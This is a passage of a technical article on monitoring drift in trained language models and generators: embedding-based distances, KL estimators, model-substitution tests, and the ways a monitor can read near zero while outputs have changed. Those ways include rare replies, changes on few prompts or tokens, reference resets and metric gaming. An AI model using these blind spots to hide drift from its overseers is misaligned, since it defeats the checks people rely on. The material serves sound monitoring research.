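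The two tests also disagreed on real services when Wang and colleagues checked nine endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway. AgentProv accepted seven as the claimed model, while the Hamming test accepted one. Nobody outside the companies knows which results are right, but on five of the nine endpoints, the providers' token counts suggested a hidden system prompt, which could explain some of the Hamming test's rejections.

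AgentProv measures only tool choice, so it would not detect that a model had become rude or dishonest if its preferences among calendar tools stayed the same. Its sensitivity also varies greatly with the kind of training. A Qwen3 model trained for step-by-step reasoning was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as they were from one another, but three models given the same chat training, called Hermes, each stayed closer to their own base model than to one another.

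A fixed set of test situations can also stop being useful if a model trains on it. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger model's choices in 48 situations. Afterward, the test no longer detected a difference between the two models in those situations, but it still did in 12 new ones.

### When only some outputs change

MMD is particularly weak when most replies stay the same. Suppose a share s of the replies to every prompt comes from a changed model and the rest from the base model. The difference between this mixture and the base distribution is s times what it would be if all replies had changed, so MMD² is s² times as large. With s = 20%, MMD² is 4% of its full value, so the test needs about 25 times as many samples for the same power.

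Cai and colleagues observed this loss with Llama models of 70 billion parameters. They applied the Hamming test to mixtures of outputs from the full-precision model and its 8-bit copy. When 20% of the outputs came from the copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the power was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, even when every output came from the copy. *Model Equality Testing* reports higher power for some small models and equally low power for others.

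AgentProv's readings follow the same rule. Wang and colleagues simulated a service that claims to run GPT-4o but answers some requests with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The reading was 6.7 × 10^−5 when GPT-4o-mini gave all the answers and 0.75 × 10^−5, the noise floor, when it gave none. When it gave half, the reading was 2.5 × 10^−5. With the floor subtracted from both readings, that is 29% of the full value, close to the 25% expected under the rule. The test detected the substitution when GPT-4o-mini gave 60% of the answers, but not at 50%.

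The loss is smaller when the changes fall on a few prompts. If all replies change on 20% of the prompts and none change on the others, a kernel that compares only replies to the same prompt gives 20% of the full MMD², and the test needs about five times as many samples instead of 25 times as many. A developer who suspects that drift affects only some kinds of request can also test those prompts separately, where MMD² has its full value.

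## How much does an embedding-based distance depend on the embedding?

An embedding-based distance can only detect changes that move the embeddings. Switching the embedding network can also change the measured distance thirtyfold for the same two sets of outputs. This dependence on the embedding matters most to auditors who have only samples.

### An embedding can hide a difference but not create one

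If π and π0 produce the same distribution of texts, any fixed function of those texts, such as an embedding, also has the same distribution under both. A true distance above zero between the embedding distributions therefore proves that the text distributions differ. But the distance can be zero even when the text distributions differ, because the embedding may map different texts to the same vector.

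The data-processing inequality states this for KL divergence: no processing of the outputs can increase the divergence between them. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, work out what is lost when a score sorts texts into clusters of similar embeddings and compares only how full the clusters are. For clusters c, the divergence splits into two parts:

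KL(π‖π0) = KL between the cluster shares + Σ_c π(c) KL( π(· | c) ‖ π0(· | c) )

The second part measures how the texts within each cluster have changed. It is never negative, and the score omits it. Suppose one cluster holds the chatbot's therapy replies and another holds everything else. After training, therapy replies still make up 10% of all replies, but the fraction of them that name a particular clinic has risen from 1% to 40%. The score is zero because the cluster shares have not changed, but the true KL is 0.12 nats. If therapy replies also rose from 10% to 50% of all replies, the score would be 0.51 nats and the true KL would be 1.10 nats.

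A near-zero reading can therefore mean that nothing has changed, that the change lies inside the clusters, or that the sample is too small to reveal it. Like the bounds computed from samples, a KL divergence computed on embeddings can establish a minimum amount of drift but cannot show that drift is small.

A network rarely gives two different texts exactly the same vector, so most of the information is lost after the embedding step. Clustering discards each vector's position within its cluster, the Fréchet distance uses only the means and covariances, and a kernel gives little weight to differences much smaller than its bandwidth.

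The guarantee also requires embedding both models' replies with the same function. If a monitor embedded each model's replies with that model's own internal activations, the embedding would change during training, and identical sets of texts could appear to differ. A monitor should therefore use one frozen encoder throughout.

The inequality bounds KL and total variation, but not a Fréchet distance or an MMD. For example, multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies the Fréchet distance by 100 without changing any output.

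### Why the Fréchet distance is above zero when nothing has changed

The Fréchet distance between two samples from the same model is almost always positive, because their means and covariances differ by chance. If the embedding has 2,048 uncorrelated features with variance 1, and each sample contains 10,000 outputs, then each feature's sample mean has a variance of 1/10,000. The squared difference between the two sample means therefore averages 2/10,000 per feature. Summed over all 2,048 features, the mean term alone averages 0.41.

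The covariance term is far larger. For d normally distributed features and n samples in each set, it averages about d²/(2n), which is 210 here. A developer can halve this bias by comparing against a very large, fixed sample from the base model, because then only the new sample adds noise. Real Inception features are correlated and vary less, so their bias is smaller. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With 10,000 images in each set, the FID was still about 8.1, and it fell towards zero as the sample grew.

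The bias depends on the distribution being measured, so it changes as the model drifts, and one can't correct a drift curve by subtracting a constant. In the example with 2,048 features, suppose training shrinks the standard deviation of every feature by 5%, as might happen when a model's outputs become more alike. The true distance rises from 0 to 5.1, but the average estimate falls from 210 to 205, so the monitor would show the model moving closer to its base.

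Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case where this kind of bias reverses a ranking. They used 2,048-dimensional distributions that resemble Inception features and compared two of them with a third. The true distances were 1123.0 and 1114.8. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1133.7 and 1136.2, and the order was wrong in all 100 repetitions. The standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, so repeating the measurement would have made the wrong ranking look reliable. With 100,000 samples, the order was right every time.

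Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found the same problem in trained image generators. Their plots of FID against 1/N, where N is the number of generated images, were nearly straight lines, but the slopes differed greatly between models. They also trained two generators with the same architecture and found that which one had the lower FID depended on N, so using the same N for every model doesn't make a comparison fair.

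Their remedy is to compute the FID at several sample sizes and extend the straight line to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample. With only two sizes, one half the other, the estimate is twice the FID at the larger size minus the FID at the smaller. In the example with 2,048 features, 20,000 samples a side give about 105 and 10,000 give 210, so the estimate is 2 × 105 − 210 = 0, the correct value.

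*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast the errors of several methods for estimating this distance shrink as the number of samples n grows, assuming that the d features are normally distributed and the reference distribution is known. All the methods have random error of order √(d/n). The ordinary estimate also has a bias of order d²/n, which Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation reduces to order d³/n². With 2,048 features and 50,000 samples, ignoring constant factors, the random error is 0.2, and the bias is 84 for the ordinary estimate and 3.4 with extrapolation.

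Chen and colleagues propose two better estimators. One extends the extrapolation to cancel further terms of the bias. The other estimates those terms from separate batches of samples, which removes the bias almost entirely. They prove that no method can substantially reduce the number of samples this requires. They tested the estimators on seven image generators and three encoders, using 300,000 samples as the reference. For each encoder, one of the two new methods had the lowest average error at 50,000 samples. With Inception features, the improved extrapolation needed only 10,000 samples to match the older one at 50,000. In some settings, the ordinary estimate was still noticeably too high at 300,000 samples.

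### An unbiased alternative

No estimator of the FID can be unbiased for all distributions. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this by mixing two distributions in proportions α and 1 − α. The average of any estimate based on n samples is then a polynomial in α, but the true FID is not, because it contains the square root of a variance. The two therefore cannot agree for every α.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues propose instead, avoids the square root. It is the squared MMD between Inception features, with the kernel

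k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching features. KID uses the unbiased form of the MMD estimate, so it is sometimes negative when the two distributions are the same. On the CIFAR-10 images, KID was already close to zero at 2,000 samples, while the FID was still large. The spread of repeated estimates also gives a fair idea of the error, which it doesn't for the FID. KID needs no bandwidth, and it compares skewness as well as means and covariances, but it can't detect differences that appear only in higher moments.

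Chong and Forsyth suggest that few people use KID because its variance is relatively high. As a form of MMD, it can also lose power in high dimensions. It is still the safer choice for a drift monitor because it is unbiased, and a biased estimate can move when only its bias has changed. But KID can't detect a change that the encoder ignores.

### What the Inception network responds to

The Inception network learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A single linear step turns its features into class scores. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, which raises the question of what the FID measures when a model generates faces.

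*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of a generated face image affect the FID most. These parts usually lay outside the face, on objects such as seat belts, bow ties and academic caps, which, unlike faces, have ImageNet classes.

They then lowered the FID without changing the generator. In one experiment, they discarded generated images until the rest matched the real photographs' distribution of ImageNet classes. In another, they generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimize the FID, and sampled 50,000 according to those weights. The table shows Fréchet distances for faces, computed with four encoders. Only differences within a row are meaningful.

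| Encoder | Random images | Classes matched | Weighted to lower the FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (ImageNet classes) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet classes) | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 |
| SwAV (no class labels) | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

The weighting cut the FID by 66% for faces and by 42% to 72% across five datasets. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that a real improvement of 60% should be clearly visible, but they saw no clear difference. KID fell just as sharply, because it uses the same features. The distance computed with a second, differently trained encoder did not show the same improvement, but the distance computed with ResNet-50, which also learned ImageNet classes, showed part of it.

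Choosing among finished images in this way is close to best-of-n sampling with the distance as the reward. It shows how far selection can lower the distance if the reward happens to favour the features the encoder measures. This can also happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a generator with help from an ImageNet network, and it reached about the same FID as a standard generator although its faces were visibly more distorted. The Fréchet distance on CLIP features ranked the two generators correctly.

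They still consider the FID highly dependable for following the progress of a single training run and spotting failures, but they doubt its reliability for comparing different architectures or training methods. A drift monitor usually follows one run, which is the more favourable case. However, training against a reward can favour some features over others, which is what made the FID misleading here.

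### Splitting the distance by direction

A Fréchet distance can also be large for reasons that have little to do with quality. The distance is the smallest average squared length of the moves that turn one fitted Gaussian into the other. Each move has a component along every direction in the feature space, so the total splits into one contribution per direction. Lee and Kim (2026) use this split in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* to identify which differences make up a given distance.

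Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, with photographs from the COCO collection. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) between the two sets was 14.6. One of the embedding's 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret the top direction, they used CLIP to find photographs that fit opposing descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene, and checked which contrast matched it best. The best match was simplicity of composition. The generated images tended to show one object and were less busy than the photographs.

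This explains why FID against COCO gets worse when Stable Diffusion takes more steps to build an image, even though a model of human preferences gives the images higher scores. When Lee and Kim raised the number of steps from 15 to 50, two-thirds of the increase in FID came from the simplicity direction. The images improved individually but became even less like COCO's cluttered scenes.

Changes in different directions also offset one another. The increases along the top 440 directions added up to 1.62 times the net rise in FID, and decreases along the remaining directions offset the excess. A drift curve could stay flat while one feature's contribution rises and another's falls. Splitting the distance by direction requires only the means and covariances that the monitor already computes, so a developer could plot the largest contributions alongside the total.

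The contributions also depend on the encoder. With features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, simplicity was again the main direction, but it accounted for 14.0% of the distance. In videos, flicker contributed less than the appearance of single frames when the encoder was trained to recognise actions, and more when it was trained without labels.

### The same images under six encoders

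In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the encoder matters in digital pathology, where researchers often replace Inception with networks trained on tissue images. They split one collection of breast tissue images into two halves of 25,000 and computed the Fréchet distance between the halves with each of six encoders. Because both halves came from the same source, this distance is the encoder's floor, the value when nothing has changed. They then used each encoder to compare the collection with images from a public archive and divided the resulting distance by that encoder's floor.

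| Encoder | Floor | Distance to the public archive, as a multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Inception | 8.5 | 16.3 |
| CONCH | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 7.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 7.3 |
| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 7.6 |

The encoders' noise floors differ by a factor of 30, and their order doesn't follow the length of the vectors. A raw distance of 100 would be a strong signal with Phikon-v2 but below the noise floor with Virchow2. Dividing each distance by its encoder's floor brings the encoders much closer together, but they still form two groups that differ by a factor of about two.

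Bhat and colleagues interpret the lower ratios as a sign that three of the encoders are less sensitive to differences between collections. They may be right, but the ratio also depends on the sample size. If the true distance is 100 and the floor is 10, the ratio is about 11. With twice as many images, the floor drops to about 5 and the ratio rises to about 21. An encoder that is sensitive to the change can therefore still have a low ratio because its features need more samples to estimate. Ratios are comparable only at a fixed sample size, and even then they depend on both sensitivity and noise.

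The choice of encoder also affected which changes appeared serious. When Bhat and colleagues altered images in 25 ways, rotating them by 90 degrees had almost no effect on the distance under CONCH, but under UNI2-h it had about half the effect of the most disruptive alteration. Two image generators had very different distances under CONCH, at 1.42 and 2.52 times the floor, but about equal distances under Inception and Phikon-v2.

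The distance also depends on whether the encoder embeds tiles or whole slides. A tissue slide consists of many small tiles, and most of the comparisons pooled the tiles from all slides. Bhat and colleagues built two collections that contained the same tiles but distributed them differently among the slides. The pooled distance can't detect this difference, but an encoder that produces one vector per slide gave a distance about 320 times as large.

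A chatbot monitor that pools replies over all prompts has the same weakness. If a model switches from refusing harmful requests to refusing harmless ones equally often, the pooled replies might look much the same. Embedding the prompt and the reply together, or comparing only replies to the same prompt, would reveal the change.

### MAUVE, a distance for text

The Fréchet distance has a poor record on text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, found that it improved as GPT-2 wrote longer passages, although long GPT-2 passages tend to wander off topic. They proposed a score called MAUVE for comparing machine text with human text. A drift monitor would put the base model's outputs in place of the human text. The calculation then has five steps:

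1. Collect texts from both models, typically 5,000 from each.
2. Embed every text with a language model, such as GPT-2 Large.
3. Pool the embeddings and sort them into clusters of nearby vectors, 500 by default. Count what share of each model's texts falls into each cluster.
4. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λπ0 + (1 − λ)π of the two sets of shares. Compute KL(π‖R) and KL(π0‖R), and plot the point with coordinates exp(−5 KL(π‖R)) and exp(−5 KL(π0‖R)).
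5. Take the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 when the shares are identical and near 0 when the models have almost no clusters in common.

The mixtures keep both divergences finite even if a cluster contains texts from only one model. With just two clusters for the chatbot whose therapy share rose from 10% to 50%, the even mixture recommends therapy in 30% of replies. The divergences from it are 0.087 and 0.116 nats, which give the point (0.65, 0.56) on the curve. The area under the curve is about 0.67.

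Pillutla and colleagues compared MAUVE with human ratings of text from four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods. MAUVE's ranking of the eight combinations had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgements of which text was most human-like, compared with 0.81 for a score based on perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is. The encoder seemed to matter little, since replacing GPT-2 with RoBERTa, a different language model, gave almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.993).

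That agreement offers only limited reassurance for a drift monitor, because a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the readings and the texts differed much more than those a monitor has to tell apart. MAUVE was 0.94 for the best sampling method and 0.02 for always picking the most likely token, which makes GPT-2 repeat itself. With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts a side, chance produces a KL of roughly 0.1 nats between the two sides' shares of texts in each cluster, so monitoring with MAUVE also requires comparing the base model with itself.

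### Why clusters work, and what they ignore

Pillutla and colleagues said MAUVE approximates a divergence between whole texts and credited its success to the properties of that divergence. Pimentel and colleagues show that the approximation is poor. They compared the probability GPT-2 assigns to each of its own texts with the share of texts in the same cluster, and found a negative correlation. Simple models based on five-word sequences tracked GPT-2's probabilities much better.

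Pimentel and colleagues computed five divergences, including KL in both directions, once with the five-word models and once with clusters. Yet all five agreed better with human ratings when computed on clusters, and two standard divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's own. MAUVE therefore works because of its clusters, not its new divergence.

Pimentel and colleagues tested what the clusters capture by taking 5,000 human-written web texts, leaving half unchanged and altering the other half in several ways. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect on the scores, and all the cluster-based divergences placed these texts closer to normal human writing than they placed the output of the largest GPT-2. Cutting texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. Attaching the first half of one text to the second half of another also raised the distance, so the clusters reflect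 coherence to some extent. Texts with all common function words removed, or with their words shuffled, scored as utterly different from normal human writing.

The distance also depends on the data used to build the clusters. Clusters built from general web text could predict whether a review was positive or negative, but not the author or topic of a text. Clusters built from collections that varied mainly in author or topic could predict those, so the embeddings contained the information and the clustering on web text had lost it. If a monitor's clusters are built from varied chatbot replies, they may group replies mostly by subject, and the monitor may miss a change in tone within each subject.

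Pimentel and colleagues warn that people can exploit these blind spots to manipulate a score, and the next section describes trivial edits that pass benchmarks for generated molecules. The same blind spots may hide small but serious errors. A misplaced "not", or a dose of 500 mg where 50 mg is right, changes very little of a text and may leave it in the same cluster.

### ASK-NN, a test based on nearest neighbours

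Clusters and kernels both impose a scale on the embedding space. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) avoids this with a two-sample test that depends only on which outputs are nearest to each other. The test pools a reference sample and a new sample, finds the nearest neighbour of each reference output, and counts how many of these neighbours also belong to the reference sample. With 250 outputs from each model and no difference between the models, the expected count is 250 × 249/499, or about 125, and a much higher count signals a difference.

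In simulations with normal distributions in 2 to 2,500 dimensions, ASK-NN was weaker than MMD at detecting a shift in the mean. It was the strongest of the five tests when the new sample had a larger variance, while an older test that counts neighbours on both sides lost almost all its power.

Distances in high dimensions explain the contrast. If the new outputs are more spread out, every output, old or new, has its nearest neighbour among the tightly packed reference outputs. ASK-NN then counts about 250 matches instead of 125. The older test counts 250 matches for the reference outputs and none for the new ones, and this total of 250 is almost exactly the number expected when nothing has changed.

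The same reasoning suggests a weakness that Zakharov and colleagues did not test. If the new outputs are less varied than the reference, all the nearest neighbours lie in the new sample and the count drops to zero. ASK-NN raises an alarm only for high counts, so it would miss the change unless the sample were very large. Optimization against a reward often makes outputs more alike, so anyone using ASK-NN to monitor drift should also run it with the samples swapped.

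Zakharov and colleagues also ran tests on real text, comparing scientific abstracts written by people with ones written by GPT-4. With embeddings from a standard sentence encoder, most of the tests detected the difference at moderate sample sizes. But ASK-NN's formula for the threshold, which assumes very large samples, didn't keep false alarms at the intended 5%. Setting the threshold by recomputing the count after randomly relabelling the pooled texts brought the rate close to 5% and left the power high.

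Factual errors were much harder to detect. The last experiment measured the distance between a language model's internal vectors for the words of a prompt and those for the words of its answer. A large distance was supposed to indicate that the answer contained claims the prompt didn't support. Across three datasets and two models, ASK-NN scored an unsupported answer higher than a sound one 54% to 78% of the time, and MMD did so 53% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This experiment judges single answers rather than whole models, so it isn't a direct test of drift monitoring, but it suggests that a representation that easily separates human from machine prose won't necessarily help detect false statements.

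### When ignoring surface detail is useful

Pimentel and colleagues argue that insensitivity to surface features may be an advantage. Current language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so a score that ignores such details can mainly reflect coherence and content, and the better agreement with human ratings supports this. The same argument applies to drift monitoring. A chatbot that switches to British spelling can have a large KL from its base model, though few users would care. An embedding-based distance would probably stay low, so a developer interested only in meaning would be right to prefer it.

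The argument assumes we know beforehand which details are superficial. That assumption is reasonable for ranking text generators by quality, because people can rate samples and check the ranking. But a drift monitor also has to detect changes that nobody expected, and nothing about training on ordinary text requires an encoder to separate a correct dose from a dangerous one.

A developer with both models' probabilities can measure KL over full replies as well as over the cluster shares. The difference between the two figures is the change within clusters. It will usually be large, since 500 clusters capture little of a reply's wording, so its size alone means little. If it rises sharply between checkpoints while the cluster shares stay the same, the developer can compare old and new replies from the same clusters to see whether only the style has changed.

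## How can a monitor read near zero when the outputs have changed?

A divergence reading can stay near zero because the embedding ignores a change or because k3 underestimates it. The developer's setup can also hide the change, depending on which replies the monitor samples, how it averages them and what it compares them with. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a failure incidental when every measurement in use looks normal but another available one would reveal the problem. Setup failures are mostly incidental, because averaging the same log-probabilities differently would often show the change.

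### Changes too rare for the batch

Suppose training leaves a chatbot exactly as it was, except that one reply in 10,000 is now a particular text to which the base model gives a probability of e^(−100). The true KL is

0.0001 × ln(0.0001/e^(−100)) + 0.9999 × ln 0.9999 ≈ 0.009 nats

About 90% of batches of 1,000 replies don't contain the new text. Every reply in such a batch is very slightly less probable than before, so k1 reads −0.0001. If the text turns up once, its log-ratio of about 91 nats, averaged over 1,000 replies, raises the reading to 0.09, ten times the true value. The estimator is unbiased, but no single batch gives a reading close to the truth. A service that answers a million requests a day would send the new text about 100 times a day.

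Real training also changes the ordinary replies, which makes the rare one harder to notice. In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, the spread of the k1 readings implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats per reply. The mean of 1,000 such replies has a standard error of 0.11 nats, so a jump of 0.09 would look like noise. The largest log-ratio in the batch is much more informative, because with a mean of 6.8 nats and a standard deviation of 3.6, a reply at 91 nats is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who logs the maximum and saves the reply that produced it can also read that reply. Code that clips extreme log-ratios to keep training stable would remove this evidence.

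The maximum log-ratio helps only once the new text has appeared. Sampling about 30,000 replies, or 30 batches, gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reinforcement learning generates far more replies than that anyway, so keeping a running list of the highest log-ratios adds almost no work.

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator can sometimes detect the change without sampling the new text, because it uses the probabilities of tokens that were not sampled. If the new text opens with a token that has probability e^(−20) under the base model, the first position alone contributes 0.001 nats to every reading. But if it opens with a common word that has probability e^(−2), and becomes unlikely under the base model only later, the first position contributes about 0.00000003 nats. The rest of the divergence then occurs after prefixes that the sample almost never contains.

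### Changes on a few prompts

The usual KL curve is an average over prompts. A divergence of 10 nats on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest averages 0.1 nats. A chatbot's answers to questions about medication could therefore change completely while the curve stays near zero, if those questions are rare among the prompts.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models safer, reports a case of concentrated drift. The KL between the trained model and its base model, measured at each token position, stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but was very low on general prompts. The method was intended to change how the model handles dangerous requests without affecting its other abilities. But a monitor that used only the general prompts would have shown almost no drift, and it would do the same for an unwanted change that was equally concentrated.

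Grouping prompts by subject and plotting a curve for each group reveals such a change if the developer has guessed the right groups. A more general check is to rank the prompts by their estimated KL and average the top 1%, but this needs several replies per prompt. Suppose all prompts have the same true KL and single-reply estimates have a standard deviation of 3.6 nats, as in the film-review experiment. With one reply per prompt, the average of the top 1% is about 9.6 nats too high by chance. With 16 replies per prompt, the excess drops to 2.4 nats, and a true difference of 10 nats stands out. Training methods such as GRPO already sample several replies per prompt, so the data are often available.

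A monitor can read near zero because the outputs changed only on prompts it doesn't include. If a change affects one prompt in 100,000, a random set of 500 prompts has about a 0.5% chance of containing an affected one. The monitor's prompts also often come from the training task, and a KL curve computed on mathematics problems doesn't measure changes in how the model answers medical questions.

### Changes in a few tokens

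Dividing the divergence by the number of tokens can hide a change in the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained and base versions of Llama and Gemma models on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. Another model had written these answers, one for each request. The KL between the two versions' next-token distributions was much higher at the first few tokens of an answer than at later ones.

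These values don't add up to the sequence-level KL, because a third model wrote the answers and the sequence-level KL requires prefixes from π. They do show how uneven the divergence can be along a single text. If two models differed by 2 nats at each of the first five tokens of a 500-token reply and agreed on the rest, the sequence-level KL would be 10 nats but the per-token average only 0.02. The few tokens that changed may be the important ones, since the first word of a reply is sometimes a "yes" or a "no" that determines what follows.

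Plotting the KL by position shows this kind of concentration. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) plots it for the first 512 tokens, with a close-up of the first 30. It also ranks tokens by their average divergence. A token can rank high merely because it tends to occur near the start, so the paper subtracts the average divergence for the positions where the token occurs. The remainder indicates which tokens the models treat differently regardless of position.

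Pooling the tokens of all replies before averaging can also hide a change, because short replies then count for less. Suppose a chatbot begins to refuse 10% of requests, and each refusal contributes 10 nats to the divergence. If refusals are 20 tokens long and other replies are 500, the divergence is 0.5 nats per token within the refusals and 1 nat per reply on average, but only 0.002 nats per token over the pooled text.

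Longer replies can also lower the per-token KL even when the model has not moved back towards the base model. If a model pads its 200-token replies to 1,000 tokens with text that is equally likely under both models, the average falls to a fifth. Repetition may have a similar effect, since a base model also tends to predict repetition once it has begun. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes a training run in which replies suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. Falling per-token KL alongside rising length is therefore a warning sign, which a developer can check by also plotting the KL summed over each reply.

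Sometimes the wrong averaging is a bug. Bajaj describes one in the code that Hugging Face's training library uses to correct KL estimates for replies from an older policy. The code should have weighted each token by its own probability ratio, but it used the average ratio over the whole reply. If one token out of 200 has become 20 times as probable and the others haven't changed, that token should have a weight of 20, but the average ratio is at most 1.1. The training loss went down as usual, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed it. That may be true of the training curves, but running the code on a two-token example with a known answer would have exposed the bug.

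### A reference that moves

A KL curve measures drift from the base model only if the reference stays fixed. The NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive runs, with a penalty of 0.0001 times the KL from a reference policy. As training went on, this term could dominate the loss and make the updates smaller. They therefore replaced the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. They did this particularly when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and sometimes the KL jumped suddenly at the same time.

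Resetting the reference model was a sensible way to continue training, and scores improved again afterwards. But it also set the KL to zero just when a rise may have signalled trouble. From then on, the KL measured the distance from a model that had already drifted from the base model.

The final KL readings of separate runs don't add up to the total divergence from the original model. If one run raises the share of therapy replies from 10% to 30% and the next raises it to 50%, the two readings are 0.15 and 0.09 nats, which sum to less than half of the 0.51 nats between the original and final models. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the KL grows with the square of the distance between the means. Eight runs that each end 5 nats from their own reference could therefore leave the final model 320 nats from the original if they all moved the mean in the same direction, 40 nats if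 they moved it at right angles to one another, and close to zero if the later runs undid the earlier ones.

A reset of the reference is easy to recognise in a log that covers the whole of training, because the curve drops to exactly zero in one step. If the log covers only the run that follows the reset, the curve starts at zero, as it would for any new model, and the only way to detect the reset is to check which weights the reference contains. A developer who keeps the original weights can score a few hundred replies under them at each checkpoint and also plot the divergence from the original model.

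Some recipes move the reference far more often. The baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the version of the policy that generated the current batch, because the paper's controlled experiments train models from scratch and have no separate reference model. Iterative variants of GRPO can also use the current policy as the reference, the paper adds. According to Lambert, recent work on agents that use tools has shifted toward controlling the gap between the sampler and the trainer. Long tasks and asynchronous sampling make this gap the usual cause of failure, so new methods ignore tokens on which the two policies differ too much. Like the KL between consecutive policies, this gap can stay small in a run that ends far from the base model.

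Even with a fixed reference, an automatic adjustment can keep the curve flat. Lambert describes how the first project to train language models on human feedback chose a target KL and adjusted the penalty's coefficient β after each step:

β_new = β × (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

When the KL is at least 20% above the target, β grows by 2% per step and doubles in about 35 steps. A flat KL curve then shows that the controller works, but the policy may still be changing, since it can exchange one kind of drift for another at the same KL. Plotting β helps because a steady rise while the KL stays level means the reward is pulling the policy away from the base model more and more strongly. Most recipes no longer adjust β in this way, so the problem mainly affects older logs.

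### A model that produces 99% noise

The direction of the KL also determines which changes the monitor can miss. The usual choice, KL(π‖π0), responds mainly to new kinds of output, while KL(π0‖π) responds mainly to the loss of old ones. A developer may end up using KL(π0‖π) because it is convenient to save a set of base-model replies once and score them under each new checkpoint, without generating new text.

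Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain how badly this can go wrong. Applied to a chatbot, their argument starts with a model π that writes a normal base-model reply 1% of the time and a string of random tokens the other 99%. Every reply y then keeps at least a hundredth of its old probability:

π(y) ≥ 0.01 π0(y), so ln π0(y) − ln π(y) ≤ ln 100

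Averaging the left-hand side of the second inequality over base-model replies gives KL(π0‖π), so KL(π0‖π) is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the replies are. For 1,000-token replies, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, even though nearly every user would receive gibberish.

Theis and colleagues were writing about image models, which researchers often judged by the log-likelihood they assign to real images. They note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a loss of 4.6 nats is hardly noticeable. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the argument and adds that likelihood therefore can't help diagnose how a generator fails, for instance whether it has stopped producing some kinds of output.

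A monitor using the usual direction, KL(π‖π0), would easily detect the same noisy model. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a uniformly random token has a log-probability of −12.2. If the base model gives such tokens an average log-probability of −17, the divergence is about 4,700 nats for 1,000-token replies.

The noisy model also produces a distinctive pattern in KL(π0‖π). A reply that begins with a few sensible words almost certainly comes from the 1% base-model component, so π continues it just as the base model would. The first token therefore accounts for nearly all of the 4.6 nats, and every saved reply loses about the same amount of log-probability, whatever its length. Theis and colleagues make the equivalent point about image classification, where the mixture would perform almost as well as the good model alone. Generating ten new replies and reading them is a simpler way to detect the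 noise than looking for this pattern.

KL(π‖π0) has the opposite weakness and can stay low when outputs lose variety. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. If the system had kept only one in 6.5 of its old replies, in their old proportions, KL(π‖π0) would be only ln 6.5, or 1.9 nats, while KL(π0‖π) would be infinite. Computing both directions covers both weaknesses, but requires scoring one saved set of base-model replies.

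### AddCarbon

In research on molecule generators, a trivial program got near-perfect distribution scores. *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) introduced benchmarks for models that propose new drug molecules. Some of these benchmarks test whether a model has learned the distribution of its training set, a selection from a database of compounds that chemists have made and tested. A good model should produce new molecules that resemble these compounds in general.

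Two of the scores are distances converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The KL score compares the generated molecules with the training set on simple properties such as weight and number of rings. It computes a KL divergence for each property separately and averages exp(−KL). The other score is exp(−0.2 × FCD), where FCD is the Fréchet distance between embeddings from ChemNet, a network that predicts biological activity. A separate novelty score is the share of generated molecules that are not in the training set.

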